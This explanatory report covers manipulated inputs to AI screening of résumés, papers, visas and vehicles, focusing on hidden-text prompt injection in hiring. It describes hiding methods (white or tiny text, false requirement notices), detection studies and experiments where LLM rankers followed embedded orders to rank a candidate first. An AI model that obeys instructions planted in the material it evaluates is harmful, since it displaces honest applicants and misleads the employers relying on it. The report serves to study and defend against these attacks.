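# Manipulated inputs in high-stakes AI screening: hiring, peer review, exams, visas, self-driving cars and flight planning

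## How an automated screen decides and how one input can reverse it

A screening system is software that scores, ranks or filters cases to determine which go forward. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, and related software now sorts research papers, exam answers and visa applications. Similar programs use camera images to decide whether a car brakes for a road sign, or position reports to decide whether a flight may follow its planned route. In all of these, the result is close to a yes or a no. Many newer systems contain a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and produces text and follows instructions in ordinary language.

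The input to a screening system often comes from someone with a stake in the decision. A job applicant writes the résumé that the software will judge, which, as Barach points out in *ResumeShield* (2026), reverses the usual trust relationship between an assessor and the material. Someone who can change the input without changing the merits of the case may be able to turn a no into a yes, or a yes into a no. Such a change of outcome is called a flip.

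### One application, from upload to answer

Hiring is the easiest field in which to follow a case through, because researchers have described its pipeline in some detail. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides it into five stages. An applicant uploads a résumé, typically a PDF. Parsing software extracts the text and sorts it into structured information. Another program turns that information into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does the same with the job description. The system then scores each candidate, either by measuring how similar the two vectors are or by having an LLM rate the candidate directly. It ranks the candidates by score and shortlists the top ones, and a recruiter makes the final decision.

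Parsing matters for manipulation because it produces text that people may never look at. A PDF can contain words that do not show on the page, so the scoring model can receive words that the recruiter does not see. The shortlist then limits which applicants the recruiter sees. Human review means that a person checks the system's result and has the power to change it. Here the review starts from the shortlist, so a person may never review an applicant just below the cut.

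A self-driving car follows a shorter version of the same sequence. A neural network, a model that learns its rules from examples, extracts features from a camera image and gives each possible object a score. The car then acts on the highest score without anyone reviewing the result first.

Designers also choose what form the answer takes. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used four LLMs and 210 résumés for 14 job roles to compare six forms: a yes or no, a graded judgment, a numerical score, a rating for each qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of a whole list. Numerical scores generally tracked real differences in qualifications better than a plain pass or fail. When the models chose between two candidates, the order of the résumés significantly affected the choice. An arbitrary ordering can therefore decide a close case even when no one has manipulated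 the résumés.

### When a manipulation changes the outcome

The decision threshold is the score or rank at which the outcome changes from no to yes. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, and an applicant's honest résumé would score 64. A manipulation that adds 8 points raises the score to 72, so the applicant gets an interview.

Write *T* for the threshold, *s* for the true score and *m* for what the manipulation adds. It produces a flip when

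*T* − *m* ≤ *s* < *T*.

With these numbers, the band runs from 62 up to, but not including, 70. An applicant with a true score of 55 reaches 63 and still fails, while one with 75 reaches 83 but would have passed anyway. The average effect of a manipulation on scores is therefore a poor guide to how many outcomes it changes, which depends on how many cases are in the band. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 8 in 100 applicants are in the band, but if the job attracts many similar applicants, it could be half of them. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, recommend extra scrutiny near decision thresholds because weaker candidates there occasionally overtook stronger ones in their experiments.

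*m* need not be the same for everyone. If an LLM follows a hidden instruction to give full marks, the true score no longer affects the result, and the band covers everyone below the threshold. Where the score measures risk, as in some visa systems, the applicant wants a lower score, so the manipulation reduces it and the band lies above the threshold.

Computer scientists call this situation strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game in which people know something about the classifier and can alter their attributes, at a cost, to get a better result. Someone 6 points short of the threshold has a reason to do this, while someone 50 points short usually doesn't. The employer could exactly cancel an 8-point manipulation by raising the threshold to 78, but that would also reject an honest applicant with 74. For one natural class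 of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the best possible classifier. For cost functions in general, they proved that even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every such problem in reasonable time.

A fixed number of places changes the picture, because now there is a victim. Take five applicants and three interviews:

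| Applicant | True score | Only D manipulates | All five manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 84 | 92 |
| B | 77 | 77 | 85 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 78 |
| D | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| E | 58 | 58 | 66 |

When D alone adds 8 points, D takes the third interview from C. C's file hasn't changed, and C has no obvious way of finding out what happened. When all five manipulate their inputs, the original order returns.

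Many real decisions work this way. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) gives the examples of Berkeley, which accepts about 15% of its applicants, and major computer science conferences, which accept about 20% of submissions. Those rates would not rise to match if every applicant improved a great deal. Liu and colleagues proved that in their model, where applicants choose how much burdensome effort to put into their scores, everyone's chance of admission in equilibrium is the same as if nobody had made any effort. But the proof assumes that effort is equally burdensome for everyone. That assumption looks doubtful for cheating, which is in effect much more burdensome for an applicant who refuses to cheat on principle than for one who does not mind. The applicant who refuses ends up in C's position.

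### Three kinds of manipulated input

In indirect prompt injection, someone places text in a document, hoping to change what an LLM does when it processes the document. This is possible because developers write an instruction, such as to score a résumé against a job description, add the applicant's résumé after it, and send both to the model as one prompt.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with queries that keep the field's contents separate from the command, so the database never runs them. An LLM has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, which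 includes both the developer's instructions and the applicant's submission. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as SQL injection. Developers can aim for channel separation, a design in which submitted material is treated only as data and never as instructions, but with present models this lowers the risk without removing it.

The injected text can take two forms. Instruction injection tells the model what to do or decide. Data injection adds hidden content, such as a list of skills that the candidate may not have, without giving an order. The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave it its first systematic treatment. The paper demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat and argued that applications built on LLMs blur the line between data and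 instructions.

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it while people still see it correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Interest grew rapidly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a deep neural network misclassify it.

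Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the large effect of tiny changes to the largely linear way in which these networks add up evidence. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and sums the results. An attacker shifts each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to see. If the attacker raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, every shift increases the total, which rises by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 0.1. Choosing the directions therefore makes the effect about 100 times larger, which can be enough to move the image across the model's decision boundary, the dividing line between one answer and another and the threshold in the flip condition.

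An attacker does not need a copy of the model. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same change to an input often fooled a second network trained on different data, so an attacker can develop the change on a substitute model. An attacker can also query the real system and learn from its answers. According to NIST, this typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques. Defences exist, but NIST describes a history of published defences that were tested against weak attacks and later broken by stronger ones.

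False data can mislead a system even when the model has no weakness. A satellite receiver can correctly calculate a position from counterfeit signals, and an LLM that gives credit for an invented degree has read the résumé correctly. Spoofing means sending a false signal that a system accepts as genuine. Better reading does not prevent these errors, and neither does channel separation. Barach excludes visible false claims from the threats that *ResumeShield* addresses, because the software evaluates them as data, as its designers intended. It does help to check the input against a source that the attacker does not control, such as the university's records or a second sensor. Data injection fits partly in both categories, because it is delivered like an injection, in text that people cannot see, but works as false data.

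### Attempts, laboratory results and real decisions

Much confusion about these attacks comes from failing to distinguish evidence that a manipulation works in a laboratory, evidence that people have tried it outside the laboratory, and evidence that it has changed a real decision.

Attempts at manipulation are the easiest to count. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found hidden injections in about 1% of nearly 200,000 résumés but did not measure hiring outcomes. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, identified 18 public preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers and reports no acceptance that resulted from one. Lin argues that the true number is probably higher, because authors can remove the text before a paper becomes public and outsiders cannot search the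 conferences' submission systems.

The great strength of laboratory studies is that they can compare a manipulated input with an otherwise identical clean one. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that moved the result in the attacker's favour, but some of these successes would not change the final decision. Baxi and colleagues counted any rise in rank as a success, so a move from ninth to eighth out of ten qualifies even if only three people get interviews. Barach counted an attack as successful if the screener obeyed the injected text, if the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the verdict improved to the most favourable class. A rise from 30 to 41 would therefore count as a success even if the applicant needed 70. Barach also reports that all 72 manipulated documents succeeded against an undefended pipeline, but the screener was a simulation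 with a built-in rule to follow any directive it recognised among the instructions. The 100% success rate results from that rule and does not estimate how a commercial LLM would behave.

Some attacks on real products also belong with the laboratory results. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews several well-known "real-world" cases and finds that in some, academics carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. Such a demonstration proves that the product can fail, but not whether anyone has ever profited from attacking it.

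Confirmed changes to real decisions are scarcer, and the clearest early ones involve simple methods. NIST reports that ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020 by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else. In a 2022 case, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had succeeded in getting fake driver's licences past ID.me's verification, with the help of wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. NIST also cites a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake web pages that steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

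Documented cases are scarce partly because proving that a manipulated input reversed a decision requires knowing what the system would have decided without the manipulation. Employers and journals rarely run that comparison, and people who cheat successfully have no motive to report it. A lack of documented reversals is therefore weak evidence that none happened, though it does not show that many did.

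### Questions to ask of each case

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that many papers on defences studied an abstract game with no plausible attacker. They wanted researchers to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system, and what the attacker is free to change. In one of their examples, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright check. The pirate can crop the picture visibly and doesn't need to make invisible changes to the pixels, because the viewers are on the pirate's side.

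The person who controls the input to a screening system is not always the person who gains from changing it. A job applicant controls the résumé, gains if the decision is reversed, and has signed the document, so the threat of a penalty may deter manipulation. A stranger who alters a road sign has signed no such document, and the passengers in a self-driving car can only be harmed by the change.

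Whether a person would notice a manipulated input depends on when they look and what they look at. A reader can't see hidden text on the printed page but can find it in the extracted text. A false position signal may look normal to anyone who sees only the receiver's output. It also matters whether anyone can undo the result. An editor can retract a paper, and an employer can reopen a shortlist, at least until somebody has taken the job, but nobody can undo a car's failure to stop at a junction.

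An honest error can often reverse an LLM screener's decision too. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 synthetic candidates and rewrote their résumés without changing the facts. They added words, turned bullet points into paragraphs, smoothed the prose, or introduced the kind of disorder that document conversion leaves behind. They then checked whether a model still preferred the same candidate in each pair. The most accurate model they tried, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its answer in 29.6% of comparisons, and the rate ranged from 28.5% to 45.6% across the models in the main results. These are small open models, well behind the current best, and the count includes pairs that went from a tie to a narrow lead, so the rate for a modern commercial screener could be much lower.

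Software updates can have a similar effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, found that upgrading between versions of a model in the same family shifted scores for the same essays by up to 13% of the scale. On a 100-point scale that is 13 points, more than the 8-point manipulation in the example above.

Where ordinary variation is that large, some applicants would still land on the wrong side of the cutoff by chance even if every cheat were stopped. The variation also makes accusations risky, because an honest applicant's file can look manipulated. Zhang and colleagues found that the résumés their detectors wrongly flagged included some with decorative text in the background colour and some with scraps of watermark from document converters.

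## Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

In the largest search for hidden text in real job applications, Zhang and colleagues checked 196,682 résumés for text hidden from human readers. The résumés were held by hireEZ, which sells recruiting software, and had names and contact details removed.

hireEZ has a commercial interest in the answer. In November 2025 hireEZ (2025) announced ResumeSense, a feature that flags manipulated résumés, and it has since built both of the study's detectors into its products. Tianlong Chen, one of the study's authors, was the company's chief AI scientist when it collected the data, according to Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University news release. That doesn't make the numbers wrong. But outsiders can't recount them, because privacy rules and contracts keep the résumés closed, although the researchers did release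 their code.

The résumés form two collections. Applicant Match, hireEZ's candidate-matching product, supplied 83,277 of them, which cover July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from applicant tracking systems, the databases where employers store applications, and cover July 2019 to December 2025.

### How the detectors work

The Hybrid Cascade Detector ("the cascade" below) begins with the PDF file and runs four tests on each piece of text:

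- Is the font smaller than about 4 points?
- Is the text almost the same colour as its background? The software treats each colour as a point with red, green and blue coordinates from 0 to 255 and measures the straight-line distance between the two. Black on white gives 442. Anything under 15 fails.
- Does the area look blank? The software draws it as an image and measures how much the pixels vary in brightness. A standard deviation below 3 means that the area is nearly uniform.
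- Does the text leave any ink? If fewer than 1.5% of the pixels differ from the background, the words exist in the file but hardly at all on the page.

About 98% of résumés raise no suspicion and pass at this point. For the rest, the cascade sends only the suspicious excerpts to an LLM (GPT-5 in the validation), which classifies each as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. The cascade flags a résumé if the LLM classifies any of its excerpts as manipulation.

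The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer ("the comparison") turns every page into an image, separately extracts all the text from the file, and gives both to a model that can read images. The model looks for words that are in the extracted text but not in the image, then judges whether someone hid them on purpose. Because the comparison doesn't depend on a list of hiding methods, it can in principle catch a trick that passes all four of the cascade's tests. But the model sometimes reported that plainly visible text was missing, and it often timed out on résumés of more than 20 pages. The comparison took 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per résumé, while the cascade took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent.

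Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on the Applicant Match résumés, and both returned valid results for 62,029 of them. They also checked samples by hand, counting a flag as correct if the text was where the detector had located it, was invisible or nearly so, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Found manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
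| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If 60% of the 276 cascade-only flags are correct, that is about 166. Adding the cascade's other 517 flags, all counted as correct, gives 683 correct flags out of 793, or 86.1%. The same calculation gives 92.7% for the comparison. The cascade's remaining 110 or so flags fell on honest applicants, about 0.2% of the honest résumés it examined.

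Zhang and colleagues describe their prevalence figures as a lower bound and take the zero in the table as a sign that missed cases are rare, but a sample of 100 is too small to show that. With none found in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. That would be some 1,800 of the 61,151 résumés, more than twice as many as the two detectors correctly found. The prevalence figures also include the cascade's false alarms, which inflate them, so the real share could be a little below the published one or well above it.

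### A peak in 2024

For the full count the researchers used the cascade alone, because it was so much cheaper.

| | Applicant Match | Tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged | 993 | 1,037 |
| Share flagged | 1.19% | 0.91% |
| Data injection, share of flagged | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Instruction injection, share of flagged | 9.5% | 4.3% |

That is 2,030 résumés in all, or 1.03%. If the 86.1% precision holds for both collections, about 1,750 of them are real cases, or 0.9% of all résumés.

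The figures in Zhang and colleagues' paper don't support the claim in their abstract, which Barach repeats, that hidden injections have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In the tracking systems, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In Applicant Match, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Both collections therefore show a fall over one year, and the tracking systems show almost no net change over two. The tracking systems average 8,700 résumés per half-year, so the gap between their peak and the latest figure is only about 50 flagged files.

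Kingery nevertheless reports that the number of manipulated résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The researchers estimated each month's number by applying the detection rate in their sample to all the résumés that passed through Applicant Match. If the rate fell by a third while the number grew sevenfold, the total volume of résumés must have grown about tenfold. The increase therefore comes from Applicant Match handling more résumés. It means more work for whoever checks them, but it is not evidence that applicants became more willing to cheat.

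The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the 2024 peak and that fear of getting caught caused the decline. Both guesses are plausible, but the researchers tested neither.

### Why most of the hidden text gave no orders

More than nine in ten flagged résumés contained only data injection. Applicants most often hid skills. Others hid work experience, a certificate, or requirements copied word for word from a job advertisement. The study didn't check whether any of it was true, so some applicants may have the skills they hid.

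Hidden text works on software much older than LLMs. Suppose an employer's system searches applications for "Python" and "SQL" and ranks them by the number of matches. The search runs on the extracted text, which has no colour, so a white word counts as much as a black one. RecruitingDaily traces the trick back decades, to when job boards first became popular. That fits the hireEZ data. In 2019, before employers had LLM screeners, the hidden text was mostly lists of skills and other job-related wording.

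Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that newer systems may also favour data injection. When parsing software sorts a résumé into fields, a hidden skill fits under skills, but an order to recommend the candidate fits no field, so the software may drop it before an LLM receives it.

None of the people quoted on how much hidden text helps applicants had measured the effect. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, chief innovation officer of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, estimated in Fortune (2024) that white text might contribute 10% or 15% of the variability between an accepted résumé and a rejected one. Dartmouth's career advice piece *The new arms race* (2025) warns that some parsers read the hidden text, some show it to the recruiter and some malfunction when they encounter it.

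Based on the percentages in the table, only about 94 résumés in Applicant Match and 45 in the tracking systems contained instructions to the model, or 0.07% of the total. About 60% of these résumés combined several techniques in one passage, and another 28% made a simple request. None used the machine-optimised strings of near-nonsense that appear in much academic work on prompt injection.

Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, describe a monitor that samples 5% of the résumés uploaded each day to the job site Indeed, and they estimate that at least 0.01% contain injections. That is about a hundredth of hireEZ's figure, mostly because the two teams counted different things. Indeed's monitor reads extracted text, in which a hidden list of skills looks like any other, so it mainly finds hidden instructions. For instructions alone, hireEZ's figure is about seven times Indeed's, which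 is a minimum.

### Who hid text

The differences between groups were modest. In Applicant Match, the cascade flagged 1.26% of applicants with a master's degree, 1.07% of those with a bachelor's and 0.56% of those with a PhD, and the order was the same in the tracking systems. The PhD figures are based on seven flagged applicants in one collection and five in the other. Entry-level applicants and executives had above-average rates, while managers had the lowest. The rate was 1.40% in Applicant Match for applicants with 15 to 20 years of experience, and about 0.8% in both collections for those with more than 20 years. Rates were higher in Asia and Europe (1.29% and 1.23% in Applicant Match) than in North America (1.01%).

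Technology, information and media produced by far the most cases of any industry, 279 in one collection and 180 in the other, mainly because so many people apply for jobs there. Its rates of 1.26% and 1.04% were close to average. Marketing and project management had higher rates in both collections. Entertainment and real estate appeared to have even higher rates, but those were based on 13 cases or fewer.

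Little can be concluded from these gaps. The gap between master's and bachelor's graduates is about 0.2 percentage points, no larger than the share of honest résumés that the cascade flags by mistake. Many of those mistakes came from design elements and templates, so if people in marketing use more decorative templates, that could explain part of their higher rate.

### What a flag means for an honest applicant

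A hypothetical example shows why detection is harder than it sounds. If 100 of 10,000 résumés are manipulated, a detector with 95% recall would flag 95 of them. With a 1% false positive rate, it would also flag 99 of the 9,900 honest résumés. The detector would classify almost 99% of all the résumés correctly, but more than half of the 194 applicants it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

Because honest résumés far outnumber manipulated ones, a detector's precision depends mostly on its false positive rate. The cascade reaches 86.1% precision because its false positive rate is about 0.2%. At 1%, its precision would be much lower. Zhang and colleagues also tested three general-purpose prompt injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated. DataSentinel found 87 of the 100, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct, so it must also have flagged more than 8,600 of the 9,900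 honest résumés. PromptArmor found seven and PromptGuard found five, because both were built to recognise instructions and most of the hidden text contained none.

The problem gets worse if an employer looks only for injected orders, which are rarer. Augey and colleagues tested models on 1,777 honest résumés from Indeed, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged seven, or 0.4%. If one résumé in 10,000 contains an injected order, a million résumés would contain 100 of them, and GPT-5 would add about 3,900 wrong flags at that rate. The real number might be lower, since the test résumés came through a monitor that looks for suspicious files and may have been harder than average.

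Some recruiters reject a candidate once a résumé is flagged for hidden text. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, quotes Natalie Park, a recruiter for the e-commerce company Commercetools, who finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates responsible. An honest applicant who is wrongly flagged under such a policy loses the job and may never learn why. This can happen repeatedly, because people send the same file to many employers, and any that use the same detector will probably get the same result.

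Even when a tool correctly flags hidden text, the applicant may not have put it there. Chen told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text. Max Leaming, who heads data science at ManpowerGroup, says in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) that recruiters and résumé-sending services have a motive to add the text themselves. It therefore matters whether recruiters reject a flagged applicant or ask about the text. ResumeSense shows recruiters the evidence and recommends follow-up questions, which at least gives the applicant a chance to explain.

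### Why a survey found 41%

The hireEZ study counts only attempts. The résumés came with no record of who was interviewed or hired, and the researchers did not test injections on live systems, to avoid harming applicants. Neil Gong, a co-author, told Kingery that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study contains no data on that. Kingery adds that a human makes all of hireEZ's final screening decisions.

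Surveys suggest far more cheating. In *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a report from Greenhouse, another hiring-software company, 41% of 1,200 US job seekers admitted to using prompt injections, and 52% of the rest said they were considering it. Fortune (2025) and others repeated the 41% figure. But Greenhouse also looks at actual résumés, and it estimated that 1% of those from the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to The Star.

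Part of the gap arises because the survey counts people who have ever used hidden text, while the scan counts files. Someone who tried it in one application out of 50 is one admission in the survey, but only one file in 50 in the scan. That can't explain all of the gap. If 41% of job seekers produced the 1% of résumés that contain hidden text, each of them would have used it in only about one application in 41, and the people who describe their experience to reporters used it far more often.

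A broader definition doesn't explain the gap either. Greenhouse describes prompt injections as hidden text designed to bypass AI filters, which covers hidden keywords, but Zhang and colleagues counted those too. It seems more likely that many respondents understood the question loosely and said yes because they had tailored their keywords or had a chatbot rewrite their résumé. They seem to have read another question loosely too. Some 36% said they had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in a video interview, which is easier to believe if it includes people who blurred their background. The scans must also miss some hidden text, but they would have to miss nearly all of it to reconcile the two figures.

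Greenhouse also reports that 22% of hiring managers had caught an injection in a résumé. This is compatible with 1% of résumés containing hidden text, since a manager who receives 100 résumés would then have a 63% chance of getting at least one that does.

ManpowerGroup reports hidden text in 10% of résumés, or around 100,000 a year. Leaming told Dodds that the 10% refers to résumés scanned with one new AI system, and that the share across all of the company's résumés is probably a "single digit percentage". The 10% includes hidden text of any kind, and no one has published a check of how much of it was deliberate.

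Individual stories are more striking than the statistics but harder to assess. One recent graduate told the New York Times that she had applied for about 60 psychology jobs with her normal résumé and got one interview. She then added hidden prompts, applied for about 30 more, got six interviews, and now works as a behavioural technician. If the prompts did nothing and every application had the same chance, a split at least that lopsided would happen about once in 200 tries. That would be impressive in a planned experiment, but this is one story from a very large pool of applicants. Greenhouse alone handles some 300 million applications a year. If 1% of them contain a trick, thousands of people will have a lucky run even if the hidden text has no effect, and reporters are more likely to hear from them than from people who got no interviews. She may also have applied for different kinds of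 jobs the second time.

Other accounts describe mixed results. Fame Razak, a London consultant, got five interview invitations within days of uploading a résumé with hidden instructions, but at least one recruiter found them and rejected him. Tom Oliver, 23, copied the idea from TikTok; a recruiter spotted the text and phoned him about it, and he didn't get the job. People Matters describes an applicant for a legal and compliance post whose résumé contained about 1,500 characters of white text. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) recounts a Reddit user's claim of getting an interview in less than 24 hours after months without success, but says nobody knows whether the hidden text was the reason.

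Leaming thinks the odds were "okay" two years earlier and are now very slim. He may be right, but his company wants applicants to believe it.

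## Whether injected text moves a candidate up the ranking

Researchers test whether hidden text helps by giving a model the same applicants with and without the added text and comparing the results. Applicants' stories and scans of real résumés cannot show whether it helps.

### One added sentence among ten résumés

Baxi and colleagues wrote ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job that required at least five years of experience. They had two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, rank all ten, and they shuffled the résumés in every round. Then they added a sentence to one résumé and repeated the ranking. The sentence was either descriptive, praising the candidate, or instructive, telling the model to place the candidate above everyone else regardless of what the résumé contained. Neither kind mentioned a skill, a job or a qualification.

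In some tests, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In others, five "stronger" candidates had ten years and five "weaker" ones had five years, which still met the minimum.

Let *b*ᵣ be a candidate's rank in round *r* without the sentence, and *a*ᵣ the rank with it. Over *R* rounds,

rank gain = (1/*R*) × Σ (*b*ᵣ − *a*ᵣ)

success rate = (number of rounds in which *a*ᵣ < *b*ᵣ) / *R*

A move from eighth to second is a gain of 6. With one altered résumé in the pool, *R* was 100.

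| Candidate with the added sentence | Model | Descriptive: gain, success | Instructive: gain, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 places, 86% | 4.1 places, 85% |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 places, 7% | 2.4 places, 60% |
| Stronger, in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 places, 59% | 2.0 places, 79% |
| Weaker, in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 places, 41% | 6.5 places, 93% |
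| Stronger, in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 places, 14% | 1.0 place, 49% |
| Weaker, in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 places, 7% | 2.6 places, 46% |

The DeepSeek results are close to the largest possible. Ten equal candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so a sentence that always moved a candidate to first place would gain 4.5 places on average. A candidate who is already first can't improve, so the success rate can't exceed 90%. For stronger candidates in the mixed pool, whose average rank is 3, the limits are 2 places and 80%, and the instructive sentence almost reached both.

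GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but often followed the instruction. Its gain of 0.638 places looks odd beside a success rate of 7.4%, because the successful rounds would have had to move the candidate at least 8.6 places on average, almost from last to first. Either the sentence had an all-or-nothing effect or one of the figures is wrong.

The experiment favored the attacker because it tested an unprotected system on closely matched candidates. The résumés shared a template, so when candidates were equally qualified, the added sentence was one of very few differences between their résumés. The prompt contained no warning about instructions inside a résumé.

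### A weaker candidate in the interview places

Suppose the employer in the mixed pool interviews the top three candidates. Without manipulation, the five stronger candidates should fill ranks 1 to 5 and the five weaker ones ranks 6 to 10, so the weaker candidates' average rank is 8. A weaker candidate who starts eighth and gains 6.5 places on DeepSeek-V3.2 finishes between first and second. This flip pushes the candidate who was third out of the interviews, even though that person has twice the experience.

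In this condition, the weaker candidate must have outranked at least one stronger rival in about 90% of rounds or more, if DeepSeek otherwise ranked the five stronger candidates first. A weaker candidate who stays behind all five can gain at most 2 places on average, by moving from eighth to sixth, while one who passes them can gain at most 7. The average gain was 6.5. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates "occasionally" outranked stronger ones, which better describes the results for GPT-4o-mini. On that model, the same candidate would move from eighth to between fifth and sixth on average and still miss the interview.

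The study had no shortlist or recruiter, so the three interviews are an added assumption. It also measured quality only by years of experience, and a real recruiter might prefer someone with five years of good work to someone with ten years of unremarkable work.

### When many candidates do it

When one of ten equally qualified candidates rises 4.2 places, the other nine fall by a total of 4.2 places, an average of just under half a place each.

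A simple calculation shows how crowding reduces the benefit. Suppose that *k* of ten equal candidates add the sentence and the model puts all of them above the rest. They share ranks 1 to *k*, which average (*k* + 1)/2, so their average gain is

5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2.

That is 4.5 places when one candidate does it, 2.5 when five do, 1 when eight do and 0 when all ten do.

Baxi and colleagues tested this with 30 rounds per setting and found the same downward trend, but the success rate on DeepSeek fell faster than crowding can explain. It approached zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained the sentence, although under the simple calculation more than half of those eight would still gain at least a place. The study didn't test why, but a sentence that appears in almost every résumé may have less influence on the model, as if it were part of the template.

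In the mixed pool, the researchers added the sentence only to stronger candidates or only to weaker ones. The gains again shrank as more of the group used it. With the instructive sentence, the weaker group gained more at first.

Real applicants are at the favourable end of this curve. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, an applicant with nine rivals has a 91% chance that none of them uses any. With 99 rivals, the chance is 37%. Hidden instructions alone appeared in about 0.07% of hireEZ's résumés, and at that rate the chance is 93% even with 99 rivals. The collapse does little to protect employers today because it happens only when cheating is far more common than anyone has found in actual files. But an applicant who copies a trick after it becomes popular should expect less benefit than the first people who tried it.

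### What the text says and where it is

Most applicants who hide text hide skills, which the ranking experiment didn't cover. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, compared four kinds of hidden text:

- an order to treat the candidate as a strong match
- a list of keywords from the job description
- an invented job that fits the requirements
- a false notice that the employer has relaxed the requirements

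The researchers collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements, matched candidates to suitable jobs, and sampled 150 pairs. Each model classified a pair as not a match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if the candidate rose by at least one class, so a rise from potential to strong match counts even if an employer would interview candidates in both classes.

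These are the success rates without any defence for some of the models, averaged over four positions in the profile:

| Model and reasoning setting | Order | Keywords | Invented job | False requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 12% | 7% | 29% | 66% |
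| GPT-5 Mini, high | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 83% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Keywords are the closest match to what real applicants usually hide, and they were the weakest attack on nearly every model. Some of their successes may be variation between runs, since the models used their default temperature, which normally allows some randomness. An older keyword search could respond much more strongly to them.

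False requirements were usually the strongest attack, but the comparison isn't fair. The order was a single sentence, while the false notice repeated its claim many times in several formats and also told the model to treat everyone as a strong match. Length and repetition may explain part of the notice's success.

With GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini at minimal reasoning, almost every candidate rose in the ranking, whatever the injected text said and wherever it was placed. The models may be that easy to sway at this setting, but such uniform results could also come from a problem with the baseline. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training focuses on whether an output is harmful, so it wouldn't block a job rating that looks harmless, but they didn't test this explanation.

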